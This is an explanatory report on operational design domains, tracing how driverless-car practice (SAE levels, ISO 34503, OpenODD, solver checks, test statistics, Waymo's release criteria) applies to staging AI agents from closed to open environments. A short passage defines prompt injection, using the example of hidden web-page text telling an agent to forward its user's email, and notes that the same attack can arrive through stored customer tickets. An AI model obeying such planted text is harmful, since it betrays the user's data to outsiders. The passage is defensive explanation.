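# Operational design domains and the staged deployment of AI agents from closed to open environments

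## What is an operational design domain, and what makes an environment open?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. The term comes from driverless vehicles, where developers and regulators use it to specify the roads, speeds and weather a vehicle may handle by itself. Developers usually start with a narrow domain and widen it as they gather evidence. People who build AI agents, which act through software, have recently begun to adopt this method.

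One example is the domain of Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that drives a car without a person's active control. In June 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (2023) gave the company a permit to offer the system for use on highways in five parts of the state and on the interstate towards Nevada, in daylight and at no more than 40 miles per hour. The permit excluded city and county streets, construction zones, flooded roads, heavy rain and heavy fog.

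That list of conditions is an ODD, and California requires one from every company that applies for such a permit. The usual definition comes from SAE International, an engineers' association, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. J3016 defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on geography, weather and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

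Each feature has a single ODD, however many variables it includes, so one car can have a parking feature and a highway feature with quite different domains. A feature works as designed only when all of its variables are within bounds. Drive Pilot, for example, is outside its domain at night, even at 30 miles per hour on a dry, approved freeway. A feature can sometimes keep operating through a brief lapse in one condition. SAE International gives the example of a highway feature that requires visible lane lines and reaches a short stretch where they have faded. It can continue for a while by following a digital map or the car ahead, and prompts the person to take over only if the lines stay hidden for longer.

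Some of an ODD's limits come from what the machine can sense or physically do. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, gives the examples of cameras that work poorly in bright, low-angled sun and stopping distances that grow on wet or icy roads. Other limits are commercial, since a manufacturer may leave out places where it sees little revenue or too much risk. An ODD in SAE's sense therefore records the conditions in which a system is intended to operate, not whether it is safe in them. Some definitions blur this distinction. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, collected six competing definitions, including one that makes the ODD the domain where a vehicle "can operate safely", which assumes what testing has to establish.

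### Why some levels of automation depend on a domain

SAE International sorts driving features into six levels by how they divide the driving between the person and the system. At Level 0, the person drives. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both, while the person keeps watching the road and corrects mistakes. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving, and the person may stop watching but must take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over. When it cannot continue, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, safer state such as a stop on the road shoulder with the hazard lights on. A Level 5 system does the same but isn't limited to an ODD.

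Levels 1 to 4 all have domains, but the domain matters much more at Levels 3 and 4. If a Level 2 feature meets conditions it cannot handle, a driver is already watching, at least in principle. At Level 3 nobody is watching, so the system has to detect that it is leaving its domain early enough for a distracted person to respond. At Level 4 it has to detect this and then handle the situation itself. Level 3 and 4 features, unlike the lower ones, therefore have to monitor their own limits and not operate beyond them. Osborne and Hawkins argue more generally that engineers of traditional systems could trust a human overseer to react to the unexpected, and that without one, engineers need much more confidence that they understood the hazards beforehand.

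Level 5 means driving anywhere on a region's roads that a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. A Level 5 vehicle may still have to pull over and wait in conditions a human couldn't drive in, such as a blizzard. A car that could drive every road in the United States but was barred from Canada would also qualify, because that limit is legal, not technical. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels from the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A driverless taxi that serves one city centre is Level 4 however well it drives. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the standard, explains that a Level 4 vehicle without controls for a driver, unlike a Level 5 vehicle, will not reach every destination.

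According to SAE International, the level numbers indicate neither how hard a system is to build nor the order in which to release systems. Driverless airport shuttles, which have run for decades, are Level 4, but they follow a fixed course behind barriers, sheltered from weather and outside events. A Level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic and rain is much harder to build. For simplicity, the levels combine who does the driving and where it happens into a single scale, though the two vary separately. A proper description of any feature from Level 1 through Level 4 therefore has to give both its level and its ODD.

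### The domain as designed, as wanted and as found

An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed to operate in. The target operational domain is the set of conditions in the place where someone wants to use the system. FAME's *Target operational domain* (2024), an entry in the glossary of an EU-funded project, takes the term from ISO 34503, a standard for describing domains, and notes that the target may contain conditions outside the ODD. FAME's *Current operational domain* (2024) defines the current operational domain as the set of conditions currently in the system's immediate vicinity.

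A toy example from Shakeri, in *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs*, makes it easier to keep these apart. Take two attributes, road type (motorway, regional or rural) and time of day (day or night). Together they give 3 × 2 = 6 possible combinations. Now suppose a feature whose ODD is just one of them:

ODD = {(motorway, day)}

A commuter who takes the motorway and then a regional road, and sometimes gets home after dark, has this target domain:

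TOD = {(motorway, day), (motorway, night), (regional, day), (regional, night)}

When she turns off the motorway at noon, the current domain is (regional, day). That is inside her target but outside the ODD, so the feature should not be driving. Three of her four combinations are like this. Someone has to improve the system until it covers them, change the journey to avoid them, or have a person drive in them.

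The example works because someone decided in advance that only two attributes count. Ten attributes with three values each would give 59,049 combinations, and a real street has no predefined list of attributes. Osborne and Hawkins warn that a complete definition for a complex, open-world environment "could be an intractable task".

### What openness consists of

An environment is open to the extent that it contains situations, actors and inputs that the deployer can neither list in advance nor control. *Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, says that a more open environment brings more uncertainties and possibly more unexpected situations. But "open" covers several properties that do not always occur together.

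The standard vocabulary for describing an agent's environment comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It classifies environments by whether the agent can observe everything relevant to its choice, whether its actions have predictable effects, and whether the world changes while it deliberates. It also covers whether other agents are present, and whether they compete or cooperate. Other distinctions are whether earlier choices affect later ones, whether time and actions come in discrete steps, and whether the agent knows the rules of its world.

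Four of the six properties that make up openness follow directly from this list: how much the system can observe, how predictable events are, how fast things change and who else acts there. Hostility needs separate treatment because it goes beyond competition. A chess opponent competes using only legal moves, whereas a fraudster can break the rules and tamper with the environment itself. The last property, whether the deployer controls the environment, is missing from Russell and Norvig's list because they describe the environment as the agent meets it, while a deployer can also change it, for example by putting up a fence.

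Predictability depends on knowing how often things happen as well as what can happen. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another reverses the proportions and gets 86%. With the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers included every kind of animal the classifier would encounter, but got its accuracy wrong because their proportions were wrong. A deployer can often count or even set these frequencies in a closed environment, but has to estimate them in an open one, where they may shift.

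An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that plans, acts through tools such as a browser or a database, observes the result and repeats. Prompt injection is text that an outsider places in an agent's inputs and that the agent treats as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain text, hidden from human readers, with instructions for any visiting agent to forward its user's email. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of which part has authority.

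Here is how five places compare. Any particular metro or database could differ.

| | Factory cell | Metro line | City street | Company database | Public web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | Nearly all of it | Most of it | Partly; parked vans hide people | Whatever the account can open | A page at a time |
| **Predictable** | Highly | Highly, apart from faults and passengers | Moderately | Queries yes, free text less so | Poorly |
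| **Pace of change** | Fast, mostly the robot's own doing | Set by the timetable | Fractions of a second | Seconds to days | Constant, but pages usually wait |
| **Other actors** | None inside the cage | Passengers and staff | Drivers, cyclists, pedestrians | Employees and other software | Anyone |
| **Hostility** | Rare | Occasional trespass or vandalism | Uncommon | Possible, through outsiders' text | Routine |
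| **Deployer's control** | Almost total | High | Slight | High over access, lower over contents | Almost none |

The factory cell and the metro are closed because people built cages, tunnels and fences to close them off. The street and the web are both open, but in different ways. On the street, a car has to respond quickly to a cyclist, but nearly everyone there wants to avoid a collision. A web agent can often take a minute to decide what to do, but anyone can write to the web, including people who write specifically to mislead agents.

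The company database is hard to classify because it is closed to outside actors but can be open to outside inputs. The deployer decides who has an account and what each account may do. But if the database stores customer emails or support tickets, strangers wrote part of what the agent will read, and one of them could deliver a prompt injection that way without ever logging in.

In the 2000s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) coordinated an early attempt to combine these factors into one measure, a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). It rated unmanned vehicles on mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. The framework rested on the sensible idea that a robot crossing a forest unaided has shown more autonomy than one crossing an empty car park unaided. Mission complexity also applies well to software. An agent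 can use the same web to look up a shop's opening hours and to book a trip with eight linked reservations, but the booking is a much more complex task.

ALFUS also had a summary scale from 0 to 10. Any single score needs weights, and there is no obvious way to weigh fog against a crowd, or a fast-changing place against a hostile one. The separate axes are more useful than the total for planning a release because the remedies differ, as with a fence, which keeps people away from a robot but doesn't help with fog.

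### Restricting the place or keeping the person

A schematic chart from Fraunhofer plots the degree of automation against the openness of the domain. At one extreme, driverless metros and caged robots are highly automated but work only in very restricted places, while at the other, driving features on public roads work in open places under human supervision. Many systems fall in between, such as freeway assistants that work only on certain roads and at certain speeds. Most developers want to reach unsupervised operation in open domains, and there are two basic routes to it.

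In staging by environment, the system works without a human supervisor from the start, but only where its developer believes it can cope. Each later stage adds roads, weather conditions or hours of operation. Waymo's driverless taxis are the familiar example. In staging by supervision, the system can operate almost anywhere, but a person supervises it and has a smaller role as its record improves. Tesla's supervised driving software is the familiar example of this approach.

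Mercedes has tried both routes. Drive Pilot took the first, and in Germany its speed limit rose from 60 to 95 kilometres per hour. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that in the United States it remained limited to particular stretches of highway in California and Nevada, and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware. In early 2026 the company left it out of the renewed S-Class, citing weak demand and high production costs. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, has since said that the push into Level 3 came too early, before the technology was of much use to everyday drivers, according to Hindustan Times' *Mercedes-Benz backs away from Level 3 autonomy, focuses on Level 2++ tech*. The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, changes lanes, crosses junctions and responds to traffic lights in cities as well as on highways. It is a Level 2 system, so the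 driver has to watch the road throughout.

The company is still pursuing the first route. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that it is working on a Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 kilometres per hour, and that Burzer expects Level 4 in its production cars only after 2030. By the company's own account, the first version failed because its domain was too small to be worth the money. Supervision avoids that problem, but the results reflect the system and the driver together, so they don't show how the system would have done alone.

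Anyone who releases an AI agent faces the same choice. A company can let the agent edit files freely inside an isolated test machine, or let it use any website but require a person to approve each purchase.

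## How is a domain written down so that it can be checked?

The permit for Drive Pilot excludes heavy rain. A driver can follow that rule roughly, but a car can't apply it until somebody decides how many millimetres an hour count as heavy. Testers need the same number to choose which situations to try, and regulators need it to compare two companies' cars. Standards bodies have therefore written a common vocabulary for operating conditions and a file format that lets a program compare a stated domain with the situation around a vehicle.

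### A common vocabulary

The vocabulary comes from ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), which engineers usually call ISO 34503. The standard applies mainly to Level 3 and Level 4 systems and sorts conditions into three groups. Scenery elements are things with a fixed location, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. A drawbridge counts as scenery even though it opens and closes, because it stays in the same place. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

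Each group branches into finer categories. Under scenery, for example, "drivable area" includes the road surface, the lane markings and the type of road, and road types range from motorways to parking spaces. Authors can stop at any level of detail, but a broad term includes everything below it. A developer who lists "rainfall" has claimed every intensity of rain. If the system can handle only light rain, the developer has to be more specific and write "less than 2.5 mm per hour". Naming a zone likewise covers everything inside it, apart from explicit exclusions.

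Conditions can also depend on one another. ISO gives the example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 kilometres per hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain. A limit can include a duration, such as two minutes of heavy rain. Clauses like these are harder to formalise than a plain list. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats domains built from basic statements mathematically, but leaves conditional statements and time intervals to future work.

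ISO 34503 drew on PAS 1883, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 2020. The international standard then overtook the British one, so BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to ISO 34503, with more examples and a fuller explanation of the grammar. The scope notice for the revision, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, mentions detailed examples describing wind and rain that vary over space and time. Neither the standard nor the guide covers basic test procedures or sets requirements for monitoring the conditions.

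A vocabulary in ordinary language does not give software a format it can parse. In April 2025, ASAM, an association of carmakers and their suppliers, released version 1.0 of OpenODD, a machine-readable format (ASAM, 2025). Users can write a domain as a spreadsheet, in ASAM's language for test scenarios, or in YAML, a plain-text format of indented names and values, and can translate one form into another. The format also covers target and current domains, so software can compare them with the ODD.

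An earlier concept paper from ASAM works through such a comparison. A city expects traffic of any density at up to 60 kilometres per hour, with cyclists, fog and snow but no lorries. A vehicle's domain has a top speed of 50, low or medium traffic, no cyclists, and only sun or rain. Dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow are therefore gaps. The difference in speed may not be one, because a car that never exceeds 50 may still be able to deal with others doing 60. Both files list the number under "speed", so a person has to know whether it refers to the vehicle or to the traffic around it.

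Writing a domain in a configuration language makes some mistakes easier to catch automatically. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote an ISO 34503 domain in Pkl, which Apple developed. Their template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. It has no default for which side of the road traffic drives on, so whoever writes the domain must choose one. Such checks catch missing or out-of-range values, but not a plausible value that is wrong.

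### Conditions that nobody listed

A restrictive definition lists what is allowed and excludes everything else, as in "motorways, in daylight". A permissive definition lists what is forbidden and allows everything else, as in "all roads except dirt roads". The names are easy to mix up because, as ASAM points out, lawyers would call "the court allows this act" permissive language, whereas a domain that lists what it allows is restrictive. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), OpenODD lets an author choose a mode for the whole domain or for individual attributes, so one definition can combine the two.

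The distinction comes from Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), a paper from a British transport innovation centre. It sets out three cases:

| | Restrictive definition | Permissive definition |
|---|---|---|
| **The author lists the condition** | Inside | Outside |
| **The vocabulary has a term for it, but the author doesn't list it** | Outside | Inside |
| **The vocabulary has no term for it** | Outside | Undefined |

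The last row matters most in an open environment. Suppose a vocabulary has four kinds of rainfall: low, medium, heavy and thunderstorm. It has no term for a cloudburst, which is ASAM's example. A restrictive domain that allows only low and medium rain excludes cloudbursts even if nobody thought of them. A permissive domain can't exclude them, because it can only exclude conditions that the vocabulary names. If someone later adds "cloudburst" to the vocabulary, every existing permissive domain that doesn't mention it will start to allow it, even though the car hasn't changed.

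ASAM recommends the restrictive mode as the overall setting. This mode also fits SAE's definition better, since a system can't have been specifically designed for a condition that nobody foresaw. But restrictive definitions can also go wrong when the vocabulary changes. If testers use the domain to pick scenarios and a new term is excluded by default, they will skip every scenario that contains it, even if the car meets that condition on the road. Connected Places Catapult concludes that neither mode prevents such errors, and recommends tying each domain to one version of the vocabulary. It also suggests an "other" entry at each level, so that an author can explicitly include or exclude, for example, all junction types that the vocabulary doesn't name.

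A restrictive definition excludes any condition it doesn't list, including unforeseen ones, but the car still has to detect when such a condition occurs, and its monitoring system was designed around conditions that somebody foresaw. Connected Places Catapult gives the example of an asteroid landing on a highway, which no reasonable regulator would require every car to recognise as outside its domain.

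Some exclusions are useless even when the car can detect the excluded condition. A developer could write a domain that includes multi-lane highways but excludes being overtaken. The car would leave its domain whenever another driver overtook it, and it could not prevent this. Connected Places Catapult proposes that a reasonable domain for a Level 4 vehicle should contain only conditions that someone can predict before the vehicle enters them. Daylight meets this requirement, and so does the absence of cyclists if the vehicle stays on roads with restricted access.

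### Checking a parking rule

Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, present a tool that translates a domain from YAML into logic and has another program check it. Their example is a parking assistant. Slightly shortened, its domain looks like this:

```yaml
supported:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    length: > 12 m
    is_curve: true
unsupported:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    surface: [puddle, snow_covered]
    location: [on_shoulder, partly_on_lane]
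allowed:
  INCLUDE_AND: [supported]
  EXCLUDE_OR: [unsupported]
```

VeriODD turns the three blocks into three formulas, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

supported = (length > 12) ∧ curve

unsupported = (puddle ∨ snow) ∧ (on shoulder ∨ partly on lane)

allowed = supported ∧ ¬unsupported

In the current situation, the parking space is on a curve and is 13 metres long, which is over the 12-metre threshold, so "supported" is true. The space is also covered in snow and on the road shoulder, so "unsupported" is true as well. "Allowed" requires "supported" to be true and "unsupported" to be false, so it is false.

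A solver called Z3 checks this by looking for values that make a set of logical statements all true at once. VeriODD gives Z3 the four facts about the parking space and the requirement that "allowed" be true. No values satisfy all of these, so Z3 returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable), and the assistant should not park there. Engineers can also run the check without a situation to find out whether the domain contradicts itself. For example, a rule that required a space to be both longer than 12 metres and shorter than 10 would fail.

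The parking rule is consistent, and the solver's verdict is correct. But consider what happens to the same 13-metre space on a curve when the surface and the location vary:

| Surface | Location | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Snow-covered | On the shoulder | Outside the domain |
| Snow-covered | Marked bay | Inside |
| Dry | On the shoulder | Inside |
| Dry | Marked bay | Inside |

Snow rules out a space only if the location is bad too. The second formula joins the two faults with "and", and ¬(A ∧ B) is the same as ¬A ∨ ¬B, so a space passes if either its surface or its location is acceptable. Perhaps the engineers intended this because the assistant can cope with snow in a proper bay. If they wanted either fault to rule out a space, they needed an "or". Both versions are free of contradictions, so the solver cannot determine which one they meant.

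The formulas have two more gaps. First, the list of surfaces covers only puddles and snow, so an icy space on the shoulder passes. This part of the rule is permissive, unlike the restrictive part about length and curves. The second gap appears when information is missing. If the car can't determine where the space is and omits the location, the solver will choose one that satisfies the rule and report that the situation is satisfiable. To be safe, an engineer would also have to check whether any possible location would break the rule.

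Rafie and colleagues ran 145 tests of their translator, each comparing its output with the expected formula. They also timed it on up to 5,000 situations, with domains of 6 and 1,000 variables, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. These results support the translator's accuracy and speed, but somebody still has to judge whether the original rule was right. The solver can help by returning example values that satisfy the rule, if any exist. An engineer may notice the problem sooner when shown a snow-covered bay than when rereading the formula.

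A rule can also exclude too much. Connected Places Catapult describes a car that cannot turn right at roundabouts. The obvious way to search for suitable tests is to reject every scenario that contains both a right turn and a roundabout. But this also excludes a drive in which the car turns right at a T-junction and later turns left at a roundabout, both of which it can do.

### What a broad domain looks like

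Real domains are not always so detailed. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* sets out the domain of the company's driverless taxis in California, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in November 2025. The domain includes freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways, at all speed limits and all times of day. It also includes "all rain, fog, and other conditions", except that the cars will not drive without a human driver when there is widespread snow or ice on the roadway. A map sets the geographic limits. In logical form, the domain for driverless operation is little more than this:

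allowed = inside the map ∧ ¬(widespread snow or ice)

Waymo's domain is restrictive about the map and permissive about nearly everything else, so a condition that nobody at Waymo thought of would be inside the domain as long as it arose within the map. Drive Pilot's permit does almost the reverse, narrowing the domain with each further condition.

The statement would be hard for a program to check. A regulator could tell from a car's location records that it had left the map. But the statement doesn't define "widespread" with a number, and ISO 34503 requires an objective measurement for every attribute. Waymo also reserves the right to change what it calls operating parameters, and may restrict some or all of its cars at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather. A car is designed to reach a minimal risk condition if it meets conditions outside the current parameters.

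Waymo therefore has two domains, a broad one on file and a narrower one that it can adjust from day to day. This lets the company pull cars off the road before a storm without filing new papers, but someone with only the filed statement can't work out where a given car was allowed to drive on a given afternoon.

### Drawing the boundary from data

Experts can usually name the limits of one condition at a time, but it is much harder to say how a dozen conditions interact. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose deriving the domain from data recorded during operation. Each record is a point in a space with one dimension per condition, such as altitude or wind speed.

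One simple way to turn points into a domain is to draw a convex hull, the shape a stretched rubber band would take around them. But a hull can include conditions for which there are no records. Suppose a car has driven at 70 kilometres per hour in dry weather, and at 40 kilometres per hour in both dry weather and heavy rain. The hull around those three points also contains 55 kilometres per hour in moderate rain, which nobody has tried.

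Christensen and colleagues instead place a bell-shaped function on each recorded point. Its value is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. To judge a new situation x, they combine the values from all the points:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

The result is between 0 and 1, and x is inside the domain if the result reaches a chosen threshold. For example, if two recorded points contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, x is inside the domain, although neither point would be enough alone. The threshold is set using a separate set of in-domain records and a stated tolerance for wrongly excluding in-domain situations.

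The method also uses records that people have marked as outside the domain. If one of them scores too high, the program shrinks the bell that contributes most to that score. It repeats this until every such record is safely outside. The team proved that the process always ends and that the order of the records doesn't affect the result. They tried it on artificial data and on a real aviation case.

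With this method, experts no longer draw the boundary themselves, but people still choose which conditions to record and which records count as outside. The data also reflect only where somebody operated the system, which may not be everywhere it would work. Because the method merges near-identical records, a situation that occurred once shapes the boundary as much as one that occurred a thousand times.

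Wiesbrock wants to add those frequencies. His comparison of cats and dogs showed that a tester needs to know how often each situation occurs, which is complicated to specify for a full domain. Suppose it rains 20% of the time and is dark 40% of the time. These two figures don't determine how often it is both rainy and dark. If rain and darkness are unrelated, the answer is 8%, but it could be anything from 0 to 20%. Listing a separate probability for every combination would supply the missing figures, but the table would be enormous, and someone would have to redo much of it whenever a category changed.

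Wiesbrock asks the person describing the domain only for the simple frequencies and, where two conditions are related, a function that describes how one depends on the other. An algorithm then calculates a full set of probabilities consistent with both. He demonstrates the approach on automatic trains, modelling the weather, the track, its signals and the roads that cross it. The probabilities are used to draw a representative set of tests from inside the domain and do not change its boundary.

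### Human categories and learned systems

All of these methods start from conditions that people have named. Philippa Ryan and John McDermid of the University of York think this is a mistake for systems based on machine learning. A neural network receives arrays of numbers, and the distinctions it learns from them may not match human categories such as roads, weather and pedestrians. Ryan and McDermid's paper, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, shows a picture of street art on a building that an image-recognition model labelled as a bus. A list of road types and weather conditions would not have warned an engineer about this error.

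The mismatch can also go the other way, since fog or rain may be hard for people without being equally hard for the model. Ryan and McDermid argue that a more precise domain, more test cases and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes", and may give engineers false confidence. They propose that engineers still use a human-made domain to design the system, then examine the trained model to find the domain in which it works, and look for gaps between the two. Engineers could then handle a gap elsewhere in the system, for example with a detector that recognises when the model is outside the domain in which it works, and retrain the model only if the gap was serious and they had no better remedy.

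Other engineers have tried to narrow the same gap by describing the domain at two levels. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) starts with expert-supplied scenarios for a system that detects drones. It describes them in terms borrowed from ISO 34503, with drones and birds as dynamic elements and the sun as scenery, then refines the result into a second domain for the machine-learning component. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes similar work by Kaakai and colleagues on aircraft that land by camera. They translated conditions for the whole aircraft into requirements on image characteristics, which a program can measure without a person having to judge whether visibility is good.

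This is an improvement, but it probably wouldn't have caught the street art, because that photograph could have had normal light and contrast. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires the system to pass an input to the model only if the input is inside the stated domain and also consistent with the data engineers considered when developing the model. A painted bus on an ordinary street meets the first condition but might fail the second, if someone can build a reliable test for consistency with that data.

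A more basic difficulty, which *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out, is that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating domain. If they could write down everything that makes a shape a pedestrian, they might not need a network trained on examples. This supports Ryan and McDermid's diagnosis but makes their remedy look difficult, because someone would have to translate the model's internal distinctions back into terms that a safety engineer can use. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible that is. Even if it worked, each round of retraining could change the model's actual domain, and engineers would then have to revise their safety measures to match.

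## How is safety inside a domain shown, and what happens at its edge?

A written domain specifies the conditions a system has to handle, but even a short one covers more situations than anyone can test. Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and testing them all at one a minute would take about two years. Each combination also covers many situations, since "medium rain, dusk, junction, cyclist" applies to any cyclist at any junction in those conditions. Developers therefore test a selection and have to justify what they infer from it about the rest.

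### Choosing the tests

Scenario-based testing breaks driving into short sequences of events, such as another car pulling out of a side street. Testers vary details such as the other car's speed, the gap it leaves and how wet the road is, then run the system through each version. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo does this for emergencies that somebody else starts. The company collects scenarios from records of human crashes and near-crashes, its own test driving and engineers' knowledge of the domain. It groups them by the kind of conflict and by who else is involved, such as a pedestrian or another car.

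In each group, Waymo compares its system with a computer model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, which makes the model more attentive than any real driver. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to react. Waymo's system has to match or beat the model across a group, though not in every variation. One reason is that the model has an unfair advantage, because the program tries braking, swerving left and swerving right and uses the best result, while a real driver has to pick one.

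Testers can also choose tests by the combinations of values they cover. Pairwise coverage means that every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of every other attribute. Ten attributes with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. One test covers 45 of these combinations, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. The method works well for ordinary software, where many faults depend on only one or two conditions.

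Three attributes with two values each need only four tests:

| Test | Weather | Light | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | No |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Yes |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Yes |
| 4 | Rain | Night | No |

The tests cover every pair of conditions, including rain at night, a cyclist at night and a cyclist in the rain. But no test has a cyclist on a rainy night, which is probably the hardest of the eight combinations. Testing every triple would include that case. In a domain with more attributes, tests that cover every triple can still miss a fault that appears only when four conditions occur together.

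Coverage also assumes that one test represents its whole category. This assumption is weak for a neural network, which may recognise one cyclist and miss another in the same rain. Wiesbrock suggests subdividing each category until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere in it, but admits that testers can hardly do this systematically. Tests chosen for coverage also don't reflect how often each situation occurs, so their pass rate can mislead in the same way as the tests on cats and dogs. Kusano and colleagues accept this limit and don't weight their scenarios by frequency, because they want to know whether the system has particular skills. They leave the overall crash rate to other methods.

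### What a clean record proves

To estimate a failure rate, testers need trials drawn at random from the conditions of use. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

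For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, at least 95% of such test runs would contain a failure.

An AI agent that completes 3,000 tasks without a failure has a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A company that runs 100,000 such tasks a day could still see 100 failures a day. The bound also depends on the tasks being independent. If testers wrote 300 tasks and ran each one ten times, and the agent nearly always does the same thing on the same task, they have closer to 300 trials and a bound of 1 in 100. The testers also have to notice every failure, and the mix of tasks has to match what users will bring.

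A good agent can fail a test that allows no failures. An agent that fails once in 2,000 tasks fails half as often as the 1-in-1,000 limit allows, but has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a formula for tests that tolerate some failures. For this agent, keeping the risks of rejecting a good agent and accepting a bad one at 5% each would take about 31,500 tasks.

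Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

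Waymo reached 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The company kept changing its software over those miles, so they don't all test the same system. The same paper distinguishes three main versions in crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 alone. Strictly speaking, the mileage count restarts with each version, though a developer can argue that much of the older evidence still applies.

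Less serious events provide evidence much sooner. Those reports contain 648 crashes in an estimated 116 million miles, which is enough to estimate the crash rate to within about 8%, ignoring uncertainty in the mileage. But the crash rate is evidence about deaths only if a system that has fewer crashes also has fewer fatal ones.

A system can also be safe on average but unsafe for one group. In an example from Wiesbrock, a train's detector must miss a person on the track no more than once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in 100 million and the detector passes, although it exceeds the limit for half the population. The developer has to show that the detector meets the limit for each group separately, which by the rule of three takes 300 million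 trials per group without a miss.

### Deciding that a system is ready

No developer can drive 275 million miles before carrying its first passenger, so readiness decisions combine several kinds of evidence. Waymo (2020) explained how it combined them for its first driverless service. Simulation can cover thousands of dangerous scenarios, but the results depend on how accurate the simulator is. Engineers can check parts of the simulator on a closed course, for example by comparing how the real and simulated cars brake. Driving on public roads is slow and expensive, but it reveals hazards that nobody thought to simulate.

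Waymo also combined road driving with simulation. When a trained person in the car took over, engineers simulated what would have happened otherwise, including how other road users would have reacted, and used the simulated collisions to estimate a crash rate. By September 2020, the company had driven over 20 million automated miles on public roads, but only 74,000 were driverless. Even 74,000 miles without a failure would show only that failures happen less than about once in 25,000 miles. Most of the evidence for removing the driver therefore had to come from supervised driving and simulation, and it depended on assumptions about other people's reactions that Waymo itself called uncertain.

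*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's more recent procedure, in which reviewers assess each release against twelve criteria. Several concern the driving, such as predicted collision rates, compliance with traffic rules and behaviour near pedestrians. Others concern the process, such as whether engineers have finished analysing the hazards and dealt with the bugs they found. One criterion, "impeded progress", covers cars that stop improperly or get stranded. Reviewers use judgement to weigh the results together, because nobody has a way to combine such different risks into one number. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but a single event can block a release, and has done so.

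When managers approve a release, they also decide how it will happen. They can leave dense fog out of the domain, send new software to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage and decide how to divide it among cities. A cap is useful when the failure rate is uncertain. If the evidence shows only that serious crashes happen less than once in a million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes below 0.1 while the company gathers more data.

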